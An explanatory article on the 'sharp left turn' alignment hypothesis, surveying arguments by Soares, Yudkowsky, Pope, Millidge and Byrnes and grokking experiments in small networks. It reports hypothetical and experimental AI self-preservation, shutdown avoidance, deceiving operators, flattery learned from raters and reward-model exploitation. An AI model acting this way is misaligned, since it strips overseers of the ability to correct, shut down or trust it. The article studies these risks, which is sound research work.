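# Reproducing the sharp left turn in the laboratory: alignment failure when capabilities suddenly generalize

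## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

The sharp left turn is a hypothesized point in the development of an artificial intelligence (AI) system when its capabilities generalize far beyond its training but the properties that made it safe do not. To generalize means to carry over to situations that did not appear in training. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. It matters because developers judge a system's safety largely by its current behavior, which would be a poor guide to how a more capable version behaves after a sharp left turn. Since 2022 researchers have argued over the idea mostly by analogy, especially with human evolution. To test it experimentally, they need to specify exactly what should happen to which system and how to measure it.

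### Soares's statement

The phrase "sharp left turn" dates from 2022. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) predicted that some team would eventually build a system able to master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world. He thought the system would probably not need explicit training for its most skilled feats, much as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. At the same moment, he wrote, "its alignment properties are revealed to be shallow, and to fail to generalize."

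He illustrates this with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains its systems in many video games and simulated environments. The team is fairly successful at getting them to pursue an objective that the operators describe in English. To make a system accept shutdown, the team trains it to let certain characters remove it from a game. To keep its impact low, the team trains it not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. The system also learns to answer moral questions, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, just as well as it answers other questions. The team concludes from these results that alignment was easy.

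Then the system's abilities improve quickly outside its training. One of OpenMind's earlier fixes, which corrected a faulty tendency to conclude that bad situations were unlikely, keeps working. The shutdown training stops working, and the system starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive the operators where that helps. Carelessness does not explain the difference, since the same team carried out both kinds of training with the same apparent success. Soares thinks that training which helps a system reason accurately still works after the turn, while training that merely restrains it does not. The main point in dispute is whether the two kinds of training really differ in this way.

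His post describes the failure in two ways that call for different measurements. Sometimes he writes that the capability gain reveals that a property was shallow all along. In that case, the system itself need not change, because the failure appears when it meets a situation its disposition never covered. Elsewhere he writes that the gain breaks properties the system had, because a more capable system has reasons to survive that conflict with its shutdown training. An experimenter who only repeats the old test situations could detect a broken property but would miss a shallow one.

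Soares has in mind intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. He does not mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and so becomes better at improving it, though he accepts that as one possible route to a sharp left turn. He points out that humans outstrip the other animals even though they understand and control their own minds too little to improve themselves this way. An experiment on the idea therefore does not require a model that rewrites itself.

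The underlying thesis comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, also from 2022, a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. Soares's post elaborates on it, as Steven Byrnes notes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote that "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." He wrote under a separate number that a fast gain in capabilities may simultaneously break many of the conditions that alignment depends on. The two points are separable, because capabilities could generalize further than alignment over years of gradual progress, and a sudden gain could leave alignment intact.

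### Which parts a laboratory can test

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong, then at the AI company DeepMind, divided the idea of a sharp left turn into three claims and added two optional ones that would make the threat worse if true.

| Claim | Content | Can a laboratory test it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capabilities generalize far, to many domains | Yes, at safe levels of capability |
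| 1a (optional) | Capabilities in different domains all generalize at the same time | Yes, by following many skills through training |
| 1b (optional) | Capabilities generalize in a discrete transition, not continuously | Yes, given frequent measurements |
| 2 | Alignment techniques that worked before fail during the transition | Yes, one technique and one property at a time |
| 3 | Humans cannot intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system through it | No, apart from some of its ingredients |

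"Far" here means that the system must perform well in domains its training did not target, without being tuned for them. Krakovna and her colleagues put this first because nobody is going to train a system directly to disempower humanity, so any skill at that task would have to come from training for something else. A laboratory can study the same pattern with harmless skills, for instance by training a model on mathematics and testing it on law.

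In its strong form, the second claim is that the more capable system needs qualitatively different alignment techniques, because it gets its capability from something new or has jumped to a qualitatively higher level. This is hard to settle, since no set of experiments can cover every technique, but an experiment can establish whether a particular kind of training, such as training to accept shutdown, still works after a particular gain in capability.

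The third claim is largely about people, who might fail to intervene because the transition is too fast to notice, because nobody is paying attention, or because they notice but cannot solve the problem in time. A laboratory experiment on a small model does not reproduce a company's staffing, deadlines or competitors, so researchers can at most measure how much training passes between the first warning sign and the failure, which bears on how long a developer would have to react.

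Yudkowsky had already described a further limit, which is that problems that arise at dangerous levels of capability may not appear at safe ones, or may return after a first patch. His clearest example is a system able to defeat its creators. It would seriously consider doing so only once it could, and a laboratory can create only an "echo" of that situation in a toy domain. He allowed that researchers might deliberately produce some later problems early. This would help to the extent that they predicted the right problems, managed to produce them, and found solutions that still worked on the real versions, which he thought "possibly kinda hard". Researchers can therefore hope to reproduce the mechanism at small scale, but finding no failure there is weaker evidence about dangerous systems than about the model tested.

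### How developers train a model

Most of the experiments that bear on these claims intervene at some stage of training, so the stages need names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, gives standard definitions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides a real example. It describes how the Allen Institute for AI and its partners built a family of language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

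Pretraining is the first stage of training. It uses the most computing power and produces a base model. Developers train the model on a huge and varied body of data, from which it learns general knowledge and language. Pretraining the largest Olmo 3 model took about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Midtraining continues the same way on a smaller, more selective dataset. The Olmo team used 100 billion tokens, weighted towards code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages.

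Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further to imitate example answers. A developer might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of radiological images with correct readings. The Olmo team fine-tuned its model on examples with long written-out reasoning, then used preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs rather than copying example answers, and the training process rewards the desirable ones and penalizes the rest. When the reward comes from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The distinction matters for alignment because a program that checks sums gives no direct signal about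 the model's honesty or its response to shutdown.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one moment in its training. Ettinger and colleagues released all of theirs, so an outsider can give the same test to a series of copies and find out when a score changed. Someone with only the first and last copies cannot tell a sudden change from a gradual one. The later stages of training can also be short. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, they took about nine days, after about 47 days of pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer documents.

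### What experimenters measure

A capability is something a model can do, and researchers usually express it as a score on a set of tasks. A capability jump is a large rise in what a model can do over a short stretch of training or after a small change in its conditions. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 80.6%, while the Olmo 2 model of the same size scored 4.6%. This difference is not a capability jump, because the two models had different training data and recipes, and comparing them doesn't show how suddenly either one improved.

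An alignment property is a measurable disposition that developers want a model to keep. Examples are the share of harmful requests a model refuses and how often it goes along with a decision to shut it down. Correct answers to moral questions are a worse measure, because a model can know the right answer and act otherwise. Soares warned in advance against taking comfort from such answers, and he is surely right on this narrow point, because moral questions at least partly test capability.

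A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it now faces. OpenMind's system faces one when it moves from its games to the outside world. In most experiments the researcher creates the shift by changing the task or the setting, but in a sharp left turn much of it would come from the system itself. Byrnes calls this a "self-generated distribution shift" and gives an example from human history, in which people invented video games, ice cream and hormonal birth control, and so faced choices that none of their ancestors had faced. An experiment that only moves a model from one setting to another does not include this kind of shift.

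A model organism is a model that researchers build or train to show a particular safety failure so that they can study it. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve a similar purpose. One reason to use model organisms, according to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), is that misalignment that arises by itself is hard to evaluate, because the truth about the model is often unknown and other influences are hard to control. Some organisms need no training, and *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that researchers made by writing a harmful goal into the model's standing instructions.

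*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) has a more elaborate set of models. The researchers trained five variants of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and gave each a single fault that appears only when its instructions suggest that oversight is low. One variant argues against shutting down, replacing or scaling back an AI system, and presents self-preservation as a practical concern. Each variant has a control trained on the same user prompts with well-behaved answers, so researchers can attribute a difference between the two models to the fault rather than the prompts.

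None of these five is a small sharp left turn, because the researchers built in each failure themselves. A model organism from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* comes somewhat closer. Its training data contained only conversations in which a user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it. The researchers then tested whether the model would also confirm wrong answers, which it was never trained to do. The training data fit two dispositions equally well, agreeing with the truth and agreeing with the user, and these differ only when the user is wrong. However, the experiment still lacks a gain in capability.

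### A gain, a loss, and a loss that the gain causes

Discussions of the sharp left turn often fail to distinguish between a fast gain in capability, a loss of alignment, and a loss of alignment caused by the gain. If a model's mathematics score rises sharply over a few hundred training steps and it accepts shutdown as readily as before, that is only a capability jump. A model that stops refusing harmful requests after someone fine-tunes it on answers that comply with them has lost an alignment property without becoming more capable.

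The harder case is a coincidence between a capability gain and an alignment failure. Reinforcement learning might raise a model's mathematics score and lower its refusal rate in the same week because so many parameter updates eroded the effects of earlier safety training. If an equal amount of training that taught the model nothing new would have eroded them just as far, the gain did not cause the failure. The failure is a sharp left turn only if the new capability itself causes the alignment property to fail. For example, a model might become able to work out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing a task, and evade shutdown for that reason.

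This is stricter than much casual use of the term. In a 2023 review beneath Soares's post, a reader complained that people in the field kept missing the part about specific dynamics. The reviewer took the claim to be about how training produces a more general and coherent system without preserving the previous system's goals. On this reading, the observation that capabilities have so far generalized better than alignment does not yet show a sharp left turn.

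The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page, last updated in December 2024, restricts the term to the loss of alignment properties "that held at earlier stages". A model that never accepted shutdown, for example, cannot lose that disposition as it grows more capable. Researchers therefore need to measure alignment before the capability gain, in situations where the model could have failed and did not.

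## Why capabilities might generalize further than alignment, and why they might not

An alignment property that held before a capability gain could continue to hold afterward. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that it would not, starting from a difference in how a system's beliefs and goals get corrected. Their critics think this difference is smaller than they claim, or that it favors alignment instead.

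### Correcting beliefs and correcting goals

Developers train a model by gradient descent, which measures the model's error on a batch of examples and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it. A model with a false belief about the world makes wrong predictions, and gradient descent reduces the error by improving the belief. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is "reality hits back", and he thinks nothing comparable happens to goals. Suppose a model could learn either to help the user or to win the user's approval. If both goals lead to the same answers on every training example, they produce the same error, and gradient descent does not favor either. The goals lead to different answers only outside training, where nobody is measuring the error.

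*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the AI company Goodfire, extends the point to what happens after training. For example, a flaw in the training data might leave a model expecting the answer to almost any logarithm problem to begin with the digit 2. If the model later has to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, its answer will clash with the rest of the calculation, or the code will fail, and the model can trace the error and stop relying on the habit. Developers might also try to train a model to be nice, but if their raters give slightly higher scores to flattery, the model could come to value seeming nice and making people dependent on it. The model might notice this about itself, but whether it tries to change depends on what it already values, because these values won't cause a calculation to fail the way the logarithm habit did.

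Careless training also harms capability less than it harms alignment, according to the same essay. If developers trained a model on Spanish Wikipedia by mistake instead of weather records, it would still become more knowledgeable. But if raters reward agreeableness over sincerity, the model becomes agreeable, and its developers may not notice. Yudkowsky likewise points out that people make systematic errors when they rate answers, so a model that fits their ratings perfectly has learned the errors too. A model can also score well by deceiving the raters.

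The flattery example supports a weaker claim than a sharp left turn, because the model never had the property its developers wanted. A capability gain could expose that defect but not cause it. People can also catch some bad dispositions during training. A reply to Ramana Kumar's *Will capabilities generalise more?* (2022) describes an AI that says it hates dogs and then denies having said so. A trainer who sees both answers can penalize the lie, which makes similar lies less likely. But the penalty doesn't determine what the model learns, which might be honesty wherever a human would lie, or something with no human equivalent.

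### Good reasoning as an attractor

An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Soares thinks good reasoning is an attractor. The same methods of thinking accurately and usefully work nearly everywhere, so very different kinds of training teach them. He takes this to explain how natural selection produced general intelligence without foresight, and it is one of his reasons for expecting AI systems to take the sharp left turn if developers push them far enough.

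The attractor has a "free parameter", the goal. A good planner can plan to cure a disease or to spread it, so training a system to plan better does not bring its goals closer to its developers' goals.

Taken alone, this makes a capability gain neutral, since an honest planner could become a more skilled honest planner. To argue that alignment would fail, Soares and Yudkowsky also appeal to instrumental incentives, which are reasons to do something because it helps with almost any goal. The standard example is staying switched on, since, as Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He compares training an AI to accept shutdown with training a system that has worked out the general rules of arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may give that answer in training, but it is very likely to stop when it meets new problems, because everything else it has learned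 points to 444. He adds that MIRI looked for a consistent formula describing an agent that accepts shutdown but does not try to bring it about, and did not find one.

This step applies to some alignment properties much better than to others. Accepting shutdown interferes with nearly any goal, while a polite tone interferes with very few. Refusing to explain how to build a weapon does little to hinder a model's goals unless the model has some use for the explanation. If the argument is right, a capability gain should damage acceptance of shutdown before it damages politeness or refusals. A laboratory that measures only refusals could therefore miss the failure.

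A commenter on Soares's post raised a good objection about the order of events. Even if accurate thinking and determined pursuit of goals share an underlying structure, a system might become superb at science long before it became determined to avoid shutdown. Similarly, someone before the industrial revolution could have argued correctly that matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, then wrongly concluded that people who learned to harness enormous amounts of energy would soon create enormous amounts of matter. The conversion takes far more energy than humans can generate. Soares's argument doesn't quantify the relationship between reasoning skill and resistance to shutdown, so it can't be used to predict how capable a laboratory's model would have to be before the failure appeared.

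Joe Carlsmith, in a late-2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, disputes how much the free parameter matters. He accepts that a very powerful system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals could produce a worthless world, but argues that developers can avoid building one and aim for a system that follows instructions and rejects options for going rogue. That system has to reject them only in the situations it encounters. Image classifiers are reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes no person would make. Carlsmith concedes that an instruction-following system might find a harmful option that its motivations don't rule out. He also thinks that the stranger its motivations are, the harder it will be for people to predict how they apply in a new case.

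### The human precedent

Inclusive genetic fitness is how successfully an organism passes on its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives who carry the same genes. Natural selection favored it in our ancestors for a very long time, so in a loose sense they had a single, exact training target. They came to want food, sex and safety rather than fitness itself, and in their environment these wants led to roughly the behavior that a desire for fitness would have produced. Humans later came to understand fitness and could have pursued it deliberately, but they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Byrnes remarks that people who explicitly wanted fitness would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

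Human capabilities, by contrast, carried over from the savannah to spaceflight. Soares notes that humans using machines far exceed other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. The Goodfire essay contrasts two inherited traits that no longer work as they once did. Adrenaline helps people when they meet a tiger but hurts them during a math test, so they learn to calm themselves because they want to do well. Sex now leads to reproduction much less often than it did, but people are not particularly motivated to correct that.

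By Yudkowsky's rough figures, farming arrived about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human takeoff, and the link between human behavior and fitness still held afterward. It broke later, when a burst of technology that included contraception changed many of the old conditions at once. If AI follows this pattern, an experimenter who tests a model right after a capability jump could find every alignment property intact. The model might fail only after using its new abilities to create options it never had in training.

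Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, in essays that Byrnes summarizes, deny that humans are a case of failed alignment, pointing out that humans are not extinct and that most still want children. Byrnes responds with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs the human brain's drives and learning process, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, and returns in 2025 to find people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Ev may or may not be pleased, but she is certainly surprised. The story weakens the case that disaster is inevitable, but it doesn't solve the problem that matters to a developer who has only seen the test environment, which is predicting what the system will do outside it.

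### Pope's reply

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), one of the essays that Byrnes answers, Quintin Pope accepts that human capabilities rose abruptly, but he attributes the rise to culture letting learning accumulate across generations rather than to brains suddenly becoming more general. Before culture, whatever an animal learned died with it, and only genes passed to the next generation. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while genetic evolution makes one. If culture passes on even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change.

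AI training has no such bottleneck, because developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the resulting model. Pope argues that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose training signal makes no reference to human values, give it roughly a billion times as much optimization as the outer process that shapes it, and then leave it unsupervised. He thinks no sane developer would do this, and concludes that evolution should not be used even as an illustration.

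Pope also denies that contraception shows a failure to generalize, in which a trained system behaves differently in a new setting. People alive today learned what they want from scratch in the modern world, so comparing them with their ancestors is like comparing two models trained on different data. This is a strong objection to using the evolution analogy to predict what a laboratory would see when it trains one model and then moves it to a new setting. The objection is weaker for a system that keeps learning after its developers release it.

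Pope thinks fast capability gains are still possible, either because AI systems speed up AI research or because they seek out training data that gives them new abilities. He expects alignment techniques to keep working in both cases. He lists eight alignment techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven capability advances, and predicts that none of the advances would catastrophically interfere with any of the techniques. He suggests picking one of each at random and checking whether the advance makes the technique less effective. This is close to the experiment needed to test for a sharp left turn, but most of his eleven advances make training more efficient or stable, as 8-bit arithmetic does, rather than suddenly giving a model a new ability. He is more worried about models that repeatedly refine their own training data, because the feedback loop could move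 a model's values away from human ones.

### Millidge's case that alignment generalizes further

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the reverse of Yudkowsky's central claim. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model predicts how people would score an answer, and the model being trained, called the policy, writes the answers. Millidge starts from a technical paper's conjecture that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy. He thinks this holds widely, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about.

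The reward model is often a small component on top of a large language model, and developers put little effort into training it. Millidge takes its success as a sign that values are simple to represent for a model that already understands the world. Pretraining supplies that understanding early, since people constantly write about their values. He adds that verifying a proof is much easier than finding one, and that young children know what they want well before they can get it. A system that judges outcomes can also usually do fine by assuming that any it is unsure about are bad, whereas a system trying to achieve something difficult has to explore and handle its uncertainty in precisely the right way.

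Carlsmith argues against the evolution analogy on the grounds that language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, so later training can build on them. Natural selection could not have made humans want inclusive genetic fitness directly, because until recently no human had the concept. He grants that a system can understand honesty without being motivated by it, and claims only that early understanding makes the motivation more likely.

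Most of Millidge's evidence is about what a system can judge, while Soares's prediction is about what it will do. This difference matters in practice. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the AI company OpenAI found that early training on documents about aligned AI changed a model's behavior in tests close to that training but not in more realistic ones. Judging can also be harder than doing. For example, it can be harder to confirm that a program has no security flaw than to write the program. Yudkowsky argues that a highly capable system's plans will depend on facts its overseers do not know, so the overseers will be unable to work out what the plans would lead to.

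Millidge himself identifies a way for a capability gain to cause harm. A policy trained directly against a reward model can find outputs that the reward model wrongly scores as good, especially when the policy is much more powerful than the reward model, as it usually is. If the policy keeps improving while the reward model stays the same, it should find more of these outputs. He also says he does not fully understand how developers would instill values in an AI agent, so his essay is better evidence that an AI will know what people want than that it will act accordingly.

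### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope's account explains only part of the jump in human capabilities. Byrnes argues that scientific progress requires people to generate and share ideas, select the ones that work, and build new ideas on those without any fixed limit. Pope explains how culture let people share ideas, but says much less about how they told good ideas from bad ones and kept building.

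A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will learn more mathematics without new data or larger brains. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, improved in a similar way, but it had a perfect simulator of the game that could detect checkmate. Byrnes therefore distinguishes selecting ideas by external evidence, such as an experiment or a proof checker, from selecting them by discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. Mathematicians built their field by discernment long before proof-checking software existed, and their discernment improved as they worked. Law, military strategy and philosophy have no equivalent of a simulator that detects checkmate.

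Byrnes uses this process of generation, selection and accumulation to argue more clearly that capabilities generalize further than alignment. The process works in any orderly universe, so a system that has it can remain competent however different its situation is from its training. The process also creates its own distribution shift, in which the system's motives have to apply to choices its developers never considered. The system cannot use experiments to check whether an outcome is good, as it can to check whether a theory is true.

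Byrnes reconciles the two camps by arguing that they describe systems with different amounts of human involvement. Millidge and Pope mostly describe AI systems that people supervise. When such a system discovers something, people can consider it and say what they now want, and the system can check with them when it is unsure. Soares and Yudkowsky describe a system that runs the whole process of discovery alone for a long time. Alignment could generalize well in supervised systems and badly in autonomous ones, so both camps could be right about the systems they describe.

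That still leaves a disagreement about autonomous systems. An optimist can argue that an AI with good motives will use its ingenuity on the problem it was given, such as protein folding, rather than on finding new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes asks how developers would ensure this. Soares has argued that open-ended discovery requires a system to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider its motives. Byrnes is unsure whether he agrees. He considers this part of the problem neither fine by default nor doomed, though he leans pessimistic overall.

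### Whether the 2025 premise still holds

Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models did not have all three ingredients "to any significant degree". He concluded that the sharp left turn had not begun and that evidence from existing models could not settle the argument. He warned that unreleased models might already be different. As of late 2026, his premise about publicly available models needs revising.

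OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal system's proof that the equations describing fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. Samantha Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and then spent 17 hours on formal verification. That order suggests that the agents settled on an argument before a proof checker had confirmed all of it, so they would have selected it at least partly by discernment. Byrnes's remark that AI had not autonomously proved any long-standing conjecture is therefore out of date, except perhaps for the word "autonomously". Konstantin Kakaes reports in Quanta Magazine's newsletter *Transformation* that the agents worked under mathematicians' direction and that a long research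 program made the result possible.

Accumulation has advanced too, though less far. *Epi* (2026) describes a research agent with a lasting memory of its code, its results and the reasons for its earlier decisions. The agent produced 120 record-setting results on problems with checkable answers. *Organon* (2026) observes that existing agents learn more about a problem as they work, but their way of doing research stays largely fixed. Its agent also revises its search method, and its final program would have placed first in one past programming contest. Agents are further behind in building on each other's work. *Large Knowledge Model* (2026) provides a shared scientific record for agents to consult, but leaves adding their own findings and failures as "the next step".

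These systems accumulate knowledge in files and databases, and Byrnes doubts that this is enough. Discussing his post *You can’t imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he imagines a language model trained on data with all linear algebra removed. He predicts that if the model were then given the textbooks, it still could not answer hard questions or extend the subject, however many notes it wrote. A human student's brain changes over weeks of study, whereas the model reads its notes with the same fixed parameters. A commenter replied that a model could learn to write notes that make a new concept quick to grasp, and that automating AI research may not require many new concepts. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) reported that no frontier model could then learn during use by changing its parameters.

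The premise therefore no longer holds for problems with checkable answers, where AI systems generate and select ideas and have begun to accumulate them. It may still hold for subjects with no way to check answers, and for learning that changes the model itself. Such learning bears directly on alignment because, as *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out, many current techniques assume a single base model that stays the same.

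Supervision has also become harder. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* described the models of its time as ones people could understand by reviewing what they did. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they produced about a century of continuous work, which no team could read in full. The mathematicians could check the proof, but researchers running an alignment experiment would need to examine what the agents did while producing it.

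### What each account predicts

A technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, as might systems that pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he does not specify the thresholds. Carlsmith objects that many people worried about alignment count bad behavior in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but ignore good behavior there. An experiment should be able to produce evidence against each account, so researchers should state each account's predictions before anyone sees the results. None of these writers gives a laboratory prediction in quite this form, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

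| Account | Which property fails | When | Under what training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Yudkowsky | Acceptance of shutdown and other limits that obstruct most goals, while accurate reasoning survives | During a large gain in general capability, or later, once the model finds new options | Any training that makes the model general enough, even if it has nothing to do with those limits |
| Pope | None in particular; any interference is modest and ordinary engineering can fix it | At no special point in a capability gain | The risk is greatest when a model repeatedly refines its own training data |
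| Millidge | Behavior that depends on a reward model's score, while the ability to judge outcomes survives | When the policy becomes strong enough to exploit the reward model's errors | Reinforcement learning directly against a much weaker reward model, with no restraint on the policy |
| Byrnes | Any motive that gives no clear guidance about the options the model has discovered | Progressively, as discoveries accumulate | Long, autonomous learning; much less failure if people review each discovery |

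## Grokking: sudden generalization in small networks

To test any of these predictions, researchers need a gain in capability they can produce on demand. Grokking is the best-understood candidate. A network that groks fits its training data early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in small networks trained on arithmetic puzzles. For one of these puzzles, researchers have since worked out what the network computes before and after the jump, and they can lengthen or eliminate the delay before it.

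### A clock with 113 hours

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7, because the count returns to zero when it reaches 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the networks behind language models, on this task. The network takes two numbers and an equals sign as input and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Each number is represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

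The researchers trained the network on about 3,800 (30%) of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs. The network had memorized those pairs after about 1,400 epochs, but it did badly on the others. Its test results barely moved for roughly the next 8,000 epochs, and then its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Memorizing the training pairs couldn't have produced that accuracy, so the network must have learned a rule.

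The rule turned out to be trigonometric. The network's first layer places each number on a circle by storing the sine and cosine of an angle. The angle for the number a is wa, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how many times the sequence from 0 to 112 goes around the circle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and going past 113 brings the total back around the circle, as on a clock. The middle of the network adds the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

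cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The network uses the matching formula for the sine. For each candidate answer c, the last layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high, so the network adds the waves for five values of k. These waves all peak together only at the right answer.

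Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except the five cut its loss (the error measure that training reduces) by 70%. This test was needed because a regular pattern in a network's weights could be a by-product that doesn't affect its output.

### What happens during the plateau

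The plateau ends because of weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Under weight decay, a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the network's error. Memorizing thousands of separate answers takes large weights, and the trigonometric rule produces the same answers with smaller ones.

From about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, the trigonometric circuit (a group of connected parts that carry out one computation) gradually forms alongside the memorized answers. Weight decay then removes the memorized answers, and test accuracy jumps during this cleanup, after the circuit has formed.

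The last step is easier to see in a simpler task. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell whether the first three digits of a 30-digit sequence of 1s and 0s contained an odd number of 1s. While memorizing, the network also used the other 27 digits, which helped it recognize individual training sequences but were useless on new ones. Weight decay smoothly shrank most of the connections to those digits, but test performance improved sharply only when the last of these connections disappeared.

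Nanda and colleagues tracked the hidden change with progress measures, quantities that change fairly smoothly before an abrupt change in behavior and are causally linked to it. The first measure was the network's loss when they kept only the five key frequencies in its output. This loss began to fall well before the jump. The second was the network's loss on its training pairs when they removed those frequencies. This loss rose during the plateau, which showed that the network was coming to rely on the trigonometric circuit even for answers it had already memorized.

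The network answered its training pairs perfectly throughout the plateau while one mechanism replaced another, so testing it only on those pairs would not have revealed the change. An alignment test made up of familiar situations could miss a similar replacement.

Getting the same warning about an unknown mechanism would be harder. Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to look for because they had already analyzed the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers typically derive progress measures from a finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

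Some newer measures require less knowledge. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tracked how cleanly a network's internal representations of different answers could be separated, which requires knowing the correct answers but not the algorithm. Across several puzzles and two types of network, between about 5% and 50% of the total improvement in separation on test examples came before test accuracy began to rise. To apply this method to honesty, for example, researchers would need examples already correctly labelled as honest or dishonest.

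### Controlling the delay

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay while training networks on addition modulo 97. They ran each setting ten times from different random starting points.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average step at which the network generalized |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 20 | None within 15,000 steps |
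| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | About 43,700 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | None |

Their explanation uses the network's squared weight norm, which is the sum of its squared weights. Call its value V₁ when the network has memorized the training data and V₂ once it has generalized. Weight decay shrinks the norm by a roughly constant fraction at each step, so the delay is approximately

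(1/γ) × log(V₁/V₂)

where γ is the rate of shrinkage, which increases with both weight decay and the learning rate (the size of each training step). If weight decay is too weak, the norm hardly falls in the time available. If it is too strong, the network can't reach the large weights that memorization requires, and there is no gap to cross. At the moment of memorization, the researchers could predict the delay with an average error of about 35%, which is accurate enough for deciding when to save checkpoints.

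The amount of training data matters because a lookup table grows with every example, while the trigonometric rule stays the same size. Vikrant Varma, who helped to divide the sharp left turn into separate claims, worked out this idea of competition between memorization and the general rule with colleagues. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which further training on too few examples makes a network return to memorization. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data the delay disappeared, but the training and test losses still fell sharply together. Generalization can therefore be sudden without being delayed, and a sharp left turn requires only that it be sudden.

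Initialization, the choice of weights before training starts, works in a similar way. Large initial weights put the network far from the compact solution, so it takes longer to get there. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) reports that multiplying the initial weights by eight produced a sharp transition even without weight decay.

These settings all affect the size of the weights, so weight size might control the delay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rescaling the weights after every step to keep their norm at a chosen level. The networks still grokked, but raising the level by a tenth roughly doubled the delay. Rescaling the weights once and then letting the norm change freely made little difference. The effect was weaker in networks with layer normalization, which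 rescales a network's internal signals and is standard in language models. Others have seen networks grok images and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm was rising. Weight size is therefore a cause of the delay in some networks, but it does not explain grokking in general.

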